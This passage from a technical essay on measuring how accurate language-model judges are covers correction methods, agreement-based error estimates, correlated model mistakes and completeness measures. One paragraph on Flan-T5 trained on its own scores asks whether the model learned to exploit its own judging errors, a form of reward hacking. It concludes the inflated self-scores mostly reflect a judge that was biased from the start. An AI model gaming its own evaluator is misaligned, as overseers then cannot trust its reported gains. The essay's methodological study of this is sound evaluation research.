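The crowdworkers ranked coronavirus first among these five, and the model ranked it last. Across all 13 descriptions, the model reversed the crowd's order in 14 of the 70 pairs in which neither judge's scores tied. Some of this disagreement is probably due to sampling error in the human scores, which are based on fewer than 200 texts per description. The p-values imply that even the gap between coronavirus and vivid imagery, 0.12 by the crowd's ratings, is less than two standard errors.

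The levels of V are harder to explain. If the crowd's judgements were the truth and the model made mistakes at the same rates in both groups, the model's V couldn't be larger than the crowd's, because J can't exceed 1. But it was always larger, and selection on the exploration half accounts for little of the gap. The crowdworkers' mistakes and hedged answers would also lower the human figures. However, even if the crowd's J were 0.74, the 0.16 reported for legroom would imply a true V of only 0.22, far below the model's 0.38. The most likely remaining cause is that the model's mistake rates differed between the groups. A halo effect would cause this, because a model that treats any complaint about a cramped, cheap flight as a complaint about legroom will accept more false cases among the low-price airline's reviews.

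The 13 descriptions also leave out the worst cases. The researchers had sent crowdworkers 21 descriptions that passed the model's significance test, and eight failed the human check. Some of those eight may describe real differences too small to detect with so few texts.

A judge's mistakes matter more when a system learns from the judge's scores. In a small experiment in the same paper, Flan-T5 had to describe how two groups of four texts differed. For each of 30,000 problems, it wrote eight descriptions and scored them itself, and the researchers then trained it on the highest-scoring one. After training, its average V on new problems rose from 0.22 to 0.37 when it judged its own descriptions, but only from 0.07 to 0.10 when crowdworkers judged them.

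Most of the difference between the two gains comes from a judge that exaggerated V from the start. Even before training, the human score was only about a third of the model's. If that proportion had stayed the same, the human score would have risen to about 0.12, close to the 0.10 that the crowdworkers gave. These numbers therefore don't show that the model had mostly learned to exploit its own mistakes as a judge. The improvement in the human score was probably real (p = 0.02), but the model's scores made it look five times as large.

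### The crowdsourced neuron study

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison, using short descriptions of units in two networks that classify pictures. Earlier studies showed people the pictures that activated a unit most and asked whether the description fitted them. A description can pass that test even if the unit doesn't respond to most of the other pictures the description fits. The paper instead measures the correlation, over all pictures, between the unit's output and the presence of the described thing. A score of 1 would mean that the description accounts for the output perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship.

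On five units with unambiguous descriptions, such as "lizard", individual crowdworkers' answers were wrong 13% of the time. This error rate is a serious problem when the property is rare. If 1% of 10,000 pictures contain a lizard, and workers err at this rate on pictures both with and without lizards, they correctly accept 87 pictures and wrongly accept 1,287.

The researchers reduced the effect of workers' errors by combining answers with Bayes' rule, which accounts for how rare the property is. If 1% of pictures have the property and two workers both say yes, they have only a 31% chance of being right. A third yes raises it to 75%. A simple majority vote would have marked the property as certainly present in both cases.

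The researchers also used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a picture and a phrase match, to predict which pictures would affect the correlation most. They showed those pictures to workers more often, then weighted the answers to correct for the uneven selection. Together the two methods reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720, or 72 cents per description.

They then compared five ways of generating descriptions on 100 units in each network. SigLIP also served as the automatic judge. In the table, the crowd columns use the workers' answers without SigLIP's predictions about what each picture contains.

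| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, crowd | ViT-B-16, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

Nine of the ten scores are lower with human judges, which Oikarinen and colleagues tentatively attribute to the workers' mistakes. On ViT-B-16, the methods rank in the same order. On ResNet-50, the best method stays first, but Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth to second. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is 0.008, and each score has a standard error of 0.013, so this change could easily be due to chance.

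The researchers conclude that SigLIP is a reliable judge of these methods, which seems right for the winner, Linear Explanations. That method had an unfair advantage when SigLIP was the judge, because the version in the study uses SigLIP to find its descriptions, but it also won when people judged alone. The evidence for the rest of the ranking is more limited because SigLIP's scores decided which five methods entered the human study. If SigLIP underrated a method enough to exclude it, the human study could not reveal the mistake.

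### Correcting the scores with a labelled subset

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can undo their effect. Solving the earlier equation for the true share gives

estimated share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to model judges. Experts and the model both label a small subset of the samples, and comparing their labels gives estimates of the model's sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator then uses these estimates to correct the model's results on the remaining samples.

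If the error rates are the same in both groups, this amounts to dividing V by J. Description A gets 0.15/0.50 = 0.30 and description B gets 0.18/0.90 = 0.20, which restores the right order. The correction needs a separate J for each description, because dividing both scores by one average J would leave B ahead.

To remove the false difference, the evaluator needs separate error rates for each group. Dividing each group's share by its own sensitivity gives 0.27/0.9 and 0.21/0.7, which are both 0.30. If the evaluator instead pools the labels from both groups, the estimated sensitivity is 0.8, and the correction raises the false V from 0.06 to 0.075.

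Estimating separate error rates precisely takes many expert labels, though. Suppose experts label 200 random samples from each group, and the model judges so many more that its own sampling error is negligible. For description A, the 95% margin of error on V is then about 0.17. Pooling the labels reduces it to about 0.05, but only by assuming that the error rates are equal in both groups. Calculating V from the 400 expert labels alone gives a margin of about 0.09, so with a judge this poor, correcting with separate error rates makes the result less precise. For description B, where the judge is much better, the corrected margin is about 0.05, compared with 0.08 for the expert labels alone.

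Lee and colleagues calculated that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above roughly 0.85 before the corrected model estimate can have a smaller variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels. At 0.95, the model is the better choice if the true share is between about 6% and 94%, a range that excludes a complaint made by 4% of passengers. They also tested seven current models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

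*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the model's acceptance rate without needing its sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator takes the share of all samples that the model accepts and adds the average difference between expert and model answers on the labelled samples. In the false-difference example, experts would accept 30% of each group, so the evaluator adds 3 points to the model's 27% and 9 points to its 21%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) separates correction methods that model the judge's behaviour from those that, like this one, treat its answers only as a helpful signal. PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference, also chooses how much weight to give the model. If the model is useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate is the experts' average.

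The choice between prediction-powered inference and the Rogan–Gladen correction depends on how the evaluator picks the samples for labelling. Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled samples to be representative. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the evaluator deliberately includes extra true cases, as long as the judge's error rates on them are typical. This is useful when the property is rare. Neither method works without adjustment if experts label only the texts on which several models disagree, because a judge's error rate on hard cases is a poor guide to its overall error rate. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reviewing those texts to find unclear rules, and they are good for that purpose.

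*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's marks can make a comparison less accurate. Model judges marked the answers of two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam questions whose correct answers were known. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. One judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), and its uncorrected marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction using the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Separate error rates gave an estimate near zero, but with an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true 4.8.

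Checking J in advance would have exposed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the two models were nearly level and the judge's J didn't differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind in mathematics, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore treats the checks for a high J and for a small difference in J between models as warning signals, not guarantees. He recommends that evaluators report whether and how they corrected the scores, where the labels came from, and the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals.

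In a ranking of hypothesis generators, the two systems being compared take the place of Gemma and Qwen. Experts should label samples from both groups for each system's descriptions, without knowing which system wrote which description. Doing this for all 60 candidates on every problem is impractical, so it makes sense to have a model screen the candidates and use expert labels for the few that decide the ranking. Where experts can't supply any labels, the only evidence about a judge's error rates is how often it agrees with other judges.

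## Estimating error rates from agreement alone

Suppose three judges each decide whether the same reviews mention a lack of legroom, and no expert can check their answers. The evaluator can still count how often each pair of judges agrees. Under strong assumptions, those three counts are enough to work out how often each judge is wrong.

Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the judges' *error rates*, the shares of reviews they mark wrongly. With yes/no answers, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, judges 1 and 2 agree at the rate

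agreement = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂.

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

The other two pairs give equations of the same form, so there are three equations for three unknowns. Say judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of reviews, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve judge 1 and dividing by the other leaves

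(1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8 and e₁ is 0.10. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so e₂ is 0.20 and e₃ is 0.30.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the error rates 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Judges with these error rates would agree exactly as often as judges with rates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, so the evaluator has to assume that the error rates are below one half.

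The formula also assumes that each judge errs equally often on true and false cases. In the invented legroom sample, 24 of 200 reviews really mention legroom. If each judge independently misses half of those 24 and makes no other mistakes, each is wrong on 6% of all reviews, but the formula gives 3%. All the mistakes fall among those 24 reviews, so two judges miss the same review more often than they would if their errors were independent across all 200.

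### When two judges share mistakes

If their errors were independent, judges 1 and 2, with error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, would both be wrong on 2% of reviews. Suppose they are both wrong on 5%, because the same phrases mislead them. Their error rates haven't changed, but they now agree on 80% of reviews instead of 74%. The formula then gives error rates of about 0.05, 0.16 and 0.32 for the three judges. It underestimates the error rates of judges 1 and 2 and overestimates judge 3's, although judge 3's answers haven't changed.

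If judge 2 repeated every one of judge 1's mistakes, the two would agree on 90% of reviews, and the formula would give judge 1 an error rate of −1.6%. The evaluator would notice that a negative error rate is impossible, but the figures 0.05, 0.16 and 0.32 look plausible.

The same thing can happen with two similar language models and one person. Let each model be wrong on 20% of texts and the person on 10%. Suppose both models are wrong together on 10% of texts, rather than the 4% expected if their mistakes were independent, and the person's mistakes are independent of each model's. The models then agree with each other on 80% of texts, and each agrees with the person on 74%. The formula gives each model an error rate of 11% and the person one of 19%, which ranks the most accurate judge last. When the two models are equally accurate, the formula ranks the person last whenever the models agree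 with each other more than they agree with the person.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

The correlation between the two models' mistakes in that example is 0.375, where 0 would mean independence. This is realistic, since the average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). That study asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority vote of 100 people as the correct answer for each of 1,000 sentence pairs.

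A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On two other datasets, the nine models were equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5 independent votes, while human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across all three datasets. Some of the models' apparent errors may not be errors, because a third of the pairs came from those that divided the annotators most, and models that disagree with a narrow human majority may share a defensible reading.

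Models' errors also overlap on multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and that more accurate models tend to share more of their wrong answers. Replacing both judges with more accurate models should lower their error rates, but it doesn't make it safer to assume their errors are independent.

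These percentages don't carry over directly to yes/no judging, where there is only one wrong answer and two mistaken judges always agree. What matters there is how often both judges are wrong about the same text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this for 15 open-weight models that marked claims as true or false. They write the rate at which two judges both accept a false claim as

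e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates on false claims. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", they found that two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims on average. Independent mistakes would account for 9.3 percentage points of that, and the correlation for the other 4.0.

Evaluators often pair models from different companies to avoid shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this practice using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate second judge will probably help more than choosing one from another company.

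### Solving for mistakes that are not independent

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, extended the three-judge method to dependent mistakes. Let e₁₂ be the share of texts on which judges 1 and 2 are both wrong. Then, with no assumption about independence,

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

Larger groups of judges have similar equations. Four judges give 11 agreement rates, one for each group of two or more, but there are 15 unknown error rates, one for each of those groups and one for each judge. Many sets of error rates therefore fit the data exactly. The method picks the set whose joint error rates are closest to those expected if the judges made errors independently.

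The researchers tested this on NELL, a system that learns facts from web pages. Four classifiers decided whether a phrase such as "Monongahela" names a river, each using different evidence, like the phrase's spelling or the verbs near it. The data covered 15 categories with about 20,000 labelled phrases each, and the researchers used the labels only to check the estimates. The three-judge formula missed the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average and gave some impossible values. The extended method missed by 0.5 points with all four classifiers, and it ranked them correctly in every category.

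A harder test used brain scans of people reading a novel. Eight classifiers guessed which of two passages a person was reading. The estimated error rates were off by 4.4 points on average with all eight classifiers, and by 11 points with only four.

These are good results, but NELL's developers deliberately gave its classifiers different evidence, whereas two language models reading the same review see the same evidence. The method also can't correct the estimates in the earlier examples. Error rates of 0.05, 0.16 and 0.32 fit agreements of 0.80, 0.66 and 0.62 without any dependence between errors, so the method would return those wrong rates.

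A fourth judge makes independence partly testable. Let A₁₂ be 2 × agreement − 1 for judges 1 and 2, and define the other pairs the same way. If all mistakes are independent, the products A₁₂A₃₄, A₁₃A₂₄ and A₁₄A₂₃ are equal. In the example where judges 1 and 2 share mistakes, adding an independent fourth judge with an error rate of 0.25 gives products of 0.120, 0.096 and 0.096. The mismatch shows that some judges share mistakes, but not whether they are judges 1 and 2 or judges 3 and 4. If all four judges have the same error rate and share mistakes to the same degree, the products are still equal, so the test can't detect the shared mistakes.

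### Latent-class models

One error rate per judge isn't enough to correct V, which requires sensitivity and specificity. *Latent-class models* estimate both. They treat the true answer for each text as a hidden (latent) variable and find the error rates that best explain the judges' answers. The usual version goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene and works in a loop:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
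2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity and the share of texts for which the description holds.
3. Use those numbers and Bayes' rule to work out how likely the description is to hold for each text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new answers until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose the current estimates are that 12% of reviews mention legroom and that all three judges have a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.875. If all three accept a review, the probability that it really mentions legroom is 97%. If two accept it and one rejects it, the probability is 58%.

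Estimating error rates from agreement alone requires at least three judges. Their answers can form eight patterns whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each judge, plus the share of true cases. With three judges, this leaves no data to test the model's main assumption, that the judges' mistakes are independent among the true cases and among the false ones. If error rates might differ between the target and comparison groups, the evaluator should fit the model to each group separately.

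Language models violate the assumption that judges make errors independently. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy, and neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the nine models' actual accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Gorbett and colleagues used a Dawid–Skene estimate as an upper bound on how often two models both accept a false claim, but on film reviews the true rate exceeded that bound for most pairs.

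### Ranking judges by their combined answers

An evaluator may only need to know which judge is best. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, ranked ten classifiers that research teams had built to decide whether documents were relevant to a search. Their "combine and score" method combined the classifiers' answers into one set of *pseudo-labels*, by majority vote or the Dawid–Skene method, and scored each classifier against those labels. In an alternative method, they took each document's label from a randomly chosen classifier, scored all ten against the resulting labels, and averaged the scores over 1,000 repetitions.

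They then compared the rankings with 1,000 expert labels. For accuracy, the estimated scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true scores under both methods. This overstates how well the methods work, because one classifier was right on only 37% of the documents and the rest on 53% to 70%, and a single outlier can produce a high correlation. The rank correlation was 0.69 for Dawid–Skene and 0.79 for random sampling. For specificity, it was only 0.29 and 0.32, which is a serious weakness when the described property is rare. Scoring the classifiers on crowdworkers' labels raised it to 0.46.

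Scoring against pseudo-labels also penalizes a judge who is better than the others. If the pseudo-labels are right 80% of the time, a judge is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the judge matches the pseudo-labels on only 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77% of texts. An evaluator who knows how accurate the pseudo-labels are can solve this equation to recover the judge's 95% accuracy.

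*Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings* (Lehner, 2014) builds a complete method on this idea. The method estimates the experts' accuracy from how often they agree, uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable answer for each case, and then estimates the system's accuracy by correcting its rate of agreement with those answers. In simulations with five categories, 5,000 cases and three experts who were each right 60% of the time, the method correctly estimated that a system was 90% accurate. When cases varied in difficulty and some mistakes were more likely than others, it underestimated good systems and overestimated bad ones. Under those conditions, experts agree more often than their accuracy warrants, so the method overestimates how likely their shared answers are to be right. The simulated experts in all of these tests made their mistakes separately,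 which two similar language models probably wouldn't.

### Asking one model many times

Repeated answers from a single model are too strongly correlated to treat as separate judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) had seven open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters judge whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer, ten times per item under each of three prompts. In the half of the study with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation (ρ) between repeated judgements of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93. By the same formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to 2.2, ten judgements were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. Asking more often barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent judgements can never exceed 1/ρ.

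A latent-class model that assumes independence greatly underestimates error when applied to repeated answers from one language model, because a language model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten appears to rarely err, even if the answer is wrong. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the estimated total error (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) was too low, with a median shortfall of 0.31. Since J is 1 minus that total, an evaluator would overestimate J by the same amount.

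Zhang and Martinez added one parameter to the model, the correlation between repeated answers. Each item then has its own probability of acceptance, which allows for items that nearly always get wrong answers. Estimating the correlation requires at least five answers per item. On the balanced half of the study, the 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true value in 90% of cases, up from none. Across the whole study, the estimate of total error was still off by a median of 0.13. The new model also still underestimated total error by about 0.10 in simulations with a correlation of 0.75.

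They also tested whether a few human labels would help. The table shows the average error in the estimated share of true cases, in percentage points, and the AUC of the method's scores for telling true cases from false ones.

| Items labelled | J ≈ 0.16: error / AUC | J ≈ 0.62: error / AUC | J ≈ 0.91: error / AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.6 / 0.65 | 2.5 / 0.82 | 1.9 / 0.97 |
| 5% | 3.0 / 0.52 | 4.0 / 0.82 | 1.4 / 0.97 |
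| 10% | 3.0 / 0.59 | 2.9 / 0.83 | 2.5 / 0.97 |
| 50% | 1.0 / 0.65 | 2.1 / 0.79 | 0.8 / 0.96 |

With a poor judge, labelling just five to seven items nearly corrected the estimated share but made the scores of individual items worse. The method normally assumes that the judge is better than chance, but when given labels it drops that assumption and has to infer from them whether the judge's "yes" means yes. In 6 of 15 trials with 5% of items labelled, it got this backwards. Labels are still worth having for ranking descriptions when J is low, because V depends only on shares. The benefit is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the labelled items so that the proportion of true cases roughly matched the whole sample. With better judges, a few labels made little difference and sometimes increased the error slightly.

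### Bounds that allow for shared mistakes

Gorbett and colleagues proved that, without labels or further assumptions, no statistic can distinguish two judges who agree on the truth from two who make the same consistent mistake. But they can catch inconsistent mistakes by asking each judge about a claim and its opposite. A judge who accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater must be wrong once. If two judges each accept both claims, they must share a mistake. The fraction of claim pairs where this happens is a lower bound on how often both judges accept a false claim.

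On three datasets, after correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. An evaluator could apply the test to descriptions by asking in separate questions whether a review "mentions lack of legroom" and whether it "does not mention lack of legroom". The second description must be the exact negation of the first. "Mentions plenty of legroom" wouldn't work, because neither description would be true of a review about lost luggage.

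Another pair of bounds can show that a model is more accurate than the average person, even if nobody knows the correct answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, start from the fact that two people who are both right must agree. Their agreement rate is therefore at least the probability that both are right. If people tend to be right about the same items, that probability is at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives

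average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between people).

For the three judges at the start of this section, the average agreement is 67.3%, so the upper bound on their average accuracy is 82%, just above the true value of 80%. Shared mistakes can only raise this bound, so they don't invalidate it. Strictly, the proof also counts each judge's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the bound looser when there are few judges.

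The model's agreement with the human majority vote is a lower bound on its accuracy if, whenever the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. If this lower bound is above the upper bound on the average person's accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average person.

Xu and colleagues checked this on images of coloured shapes, where counting gives the right answer. Ten crowdworkers labelled the most common colour or shape in each image, and both bounds held. They then applied the method to the SNLI test set, which has 10,000 sentence pairs, each with five human labels for whether one sentence follows from the other. The bound on average human accuracy was 87.9%, or 90.4% in the stricter version, and the model SemBERT agreed with the majority label on 91.9% of pairs. They calculated more than 99.9% confidence that SemBERT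 beats the average annotator. That figure accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

The assumption about the model is doubtful for a judge that has learned from people. Suppose a fifth of the reviews complain about a cramped flight without mentioning legroom, and 60% of people wrongly accept them. On all other reviews, people are right 99% of the time. The average person is then right on 87% of reviews, but the majority vote of a large crowd is right on only 80%. A model that always copies the majority is also right on 80%, but its 100% agreement with the majority is above the human bound of 94%, so the method would wrongly rate it as better than the average person. The 2023 version of the paper lists collusion between annotators as a case in which the assumptions may fail, and Xu and colleagues advise checking the assumptions on a small set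 of trusted labels where possible.

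## Comparing systems when the best achievable error is unknown

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, an error of 0.20 can be excellent or poor, depending on the task. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) illustrate this in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* with forecasts that are right 55% of the time. That accuracy is a striking success when predicting from past prices whether a share will rise or fall, but very weak when predicting the movement of a planet.

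Some pairs of text groups are harder to tell apart than others. A passenger of any airline might write "Great flight, thank you", and no reader could tell which airline it was. Suppose 30% of the reviews in each of two groups are interchangeable like this, while the wording of every other review identifies the airline. The best possible rule sorts the other 70% correctly and guesses on the rest, so it gets 15% wrong. A description with an error of 20% would be excellent for these groups. If only 2% of the reviews were interchangeable, the best rule would get 1% wrong, and an error of 20% would be poor.

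The error of the best possible rule is the *irreducible error*, or floor. Nobody knows it for real reviews, so evaluators have to estimate it or compare systems in a way that doesn't depend on it.

### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose reporting how much of the predictable variation a model captures. They call this share *completeness*:

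completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of a naive rule − irreducible error).

When two groups count equally, the naive rule is a coin toss, which has an error of 0.5. A description with an error of 0.20 is 0.30/0.35 = 86% complete if the best achievable error is 0.15, and 0.30/0.49 = 61% complete if it is 0.01.

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, applies the formula to economic experiments. In one, 179 students stated the lowest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. Predicting that everyone asks for the lottery's average payout gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people can misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, reduced this to 67.38. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable for any rule that uses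 only the lottery, because students gave different answers for the same lottery.

The researchers estimated the lowest achievable error with a *lookup table*, which predicts the average of the other students' answers to the same lottery. Its error was 65.58. Prospect theory is therefore (103.81 − 67.38)/(103.81 − 65.58) = 95% complete, and another formula based on the same prizes and probabilities could hardly improve on it.

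Theories of how people perceive randomness do much worse. Participants typed strings of eight coin flips that were supposed to look random, and the theories predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. Always giving heads a probability of one half produces a squared error of 0.25. The best theory reached 0.2492 and the lookup table 0.2441, so the theory reduced the error by 0.0008 out of a possible 0.0059, or 14%. The introduction to the 2019 paper gives 24%, but the squared errors in its results support 14%, and Kleinberg and colleagues reported about 15% in 2017.

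A third experiment is closer to the sorting test because it also measures error as the share of wrong predictions. People chose one of three options in a game against another player. The theory used to predict their choices was that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason.

| Games | Guessing | Theory | Lookup table | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No option is always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
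| The theory never predicts the outcome with the highest joint payoff | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 67% |
| One option is much better against a random opponent | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

The theory has lower error on the second set of games than on the first because choices in the second set are easier to predict. It works equally well on both sets when measured by completeness.

The best achievable error also depends on what information a rule may use. In the coin-flip data, a lookup table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips had an error of 0.2464, achieving about 60% of the improvement possible with the full sequence. A yes/no description reduces a text even further, to a single answer. The best one-sentence description of two groups may therefore be far from complete when measured against the error of a rule that can use the whole text.

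### Fitted theories and pooled results

These figures show each theory at its best, because the researchers chose its parameters to fit other answers from the same experiment. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) scores theories without fitting them to the new data. She draws 1,000 sets of parameters from the range that earlier studies make plausible and averages the prediction error across them.

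On the same lottery experiment, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness. Expected utility theory, which assumes that people use the true probabilities, kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, in which outcomes below a person's expectations count for more, kept only 3%, so nearly all its apparent success came from fitting. Keeping a high share does not make a theory good, because the theory may have had little completeness to begin with. Expected utility theory was only 11% complete in the 2019 analysis.

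Einsiedler also proves that completeness over a collection of tasks, where a task is one pair of groups to describe, is a weighted average of completeness on each task. A task's weight depends on how often it occurs and how much room for improvement it has. Suppose a system is 80% complete on a task with a floor of 0.05 and 20% complete on a task with a floor of 0.40. The possible improvements are 0.45 and 0.10, so pooled completeness is (0.36 + 0.02)/0.55 = 69%, while the plain average is 50%. The pooled figure mostly reflects the groups that are easy to tell apart. Evaluators who care equally about every task should report the plain average.

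### A classifier as a stand-in for the floor

A lookup table needs many observations of each distinct input. The lottery experiment had about 178 answers per lottery. When Fudenberg and colleagues used only a tenth of their coin-flip strings, which left about 17 for each seven-flip sequence, the table's error rose to 0.2592, worse than always predicting one half. Almost no review occurs twice, so a lookup table for reviews would be useless.

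In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) says that the best achievable error is usually unknown outside the laboratory, and that researchers can use the error of a flexible machine-learning algorithm in its place. For two groups of texts, the evaluator trains a classifier on part of each group and measures its error on the rest. This adds little work because both of Zhong and colleagues' systems already train such a classifier to find the texts most typical of each group, which they then show to GPT-3.

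Apart from sampling error, the classifier's error on new texts is an upper bound on the floor. If it gets 18% wrong, the best possible rule gets at most 18% wrong, but might get only 10% wrong. Completeness calculated from the classifier's error is too high whenever the classifier makes more errors than the best possible rule. On the first set of games in the table above, an ensemble of decision trees had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.41 for the lookup table. Using the trees' error as the floor would have made the theory appear 0.17/0.21 = 81% complete instead of 68%.

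Liang suggests varying the amount of training data to find out whether more would help. If the classifier's error is still falling when all the data are in use, the best achievable error is probably lower. If the error has levelled off, that is weaker evidence that the classifier has reached the best achievable error, because a different kind of classifier might do better. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that "irreducible" only means irreducible with current models and information, and that the practical limit can't be measured.

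A classifier can also set the floor too low for this purpose. Many reviews name the airline, so a classifier could sort them almost perfectly by looking for the name, but an analyst would learn nothing about customers' concerns from "mentions the airline's name". Removing such giveaways before training makes the comparison more useful. Even then, the classifier can combine thousands of small clues that no short phrase could express.

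The judge causes another mismatch because, unlike the classifier, the description needs a judge. If the judge's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.625, a description that is really 86% complete will appear 54% complete. The evaluator might blame the description for the judge's mistakes.

### Comparing two systems without knowing the floor

Suppose system A has an error of 0.20 and system B an error of 0.23 on the same groups. A's error is 0.03 lower, which is 13% of B's error. But some of B's error is unavoidable. If the lowest achievable error is 0.15, B's avoidable error is 0.08 and A's is 0.05, which is 37.5% lower.

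| Assumed floor | Reduction in avoidable error | Completeness of A | Completeness of B | Ratio of completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13% | 60% | 54% | 1.11 |
| 0.10 | 23% | 75% | 68% | 1.11 |
| 0.15 | 37.5% | 86% | 77% | 1.11 |
| 0.18 | 60% | 94% | 84% | 1.11 |

The reduction in avoidable error is very sensitive to the assumed floor and grows as that floor rises. An evaluator who takes the floor from a mediocre classifier will therefore exaggerate A's advantage. If the classifier's error is 0.18, the evaluator can conclude only that the true reduction is between 13% and 60%.

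The last column stays the same because both completeness figures have the same denominator, which cancels. The ratio is simply A's improvement over chance divided by B's:

(0.50 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.23) = 0.30/0.27 = 1.11.

A's improvement over chance is 11% larger than B's, whatever the best achievable error is. V is twice the improvement over chance, so the ratio of A's V to B's is also 1.11.

A judge factor J also cancels from the ratio if it is the same for both systems' descriptions. With J = 0.625, the observed errors are 0.3125 and 0.331, so the difference shrinks from 0.03 to 0.019 and the raw relative reduction from 13% to 6%, but the ratio is still 1.11.

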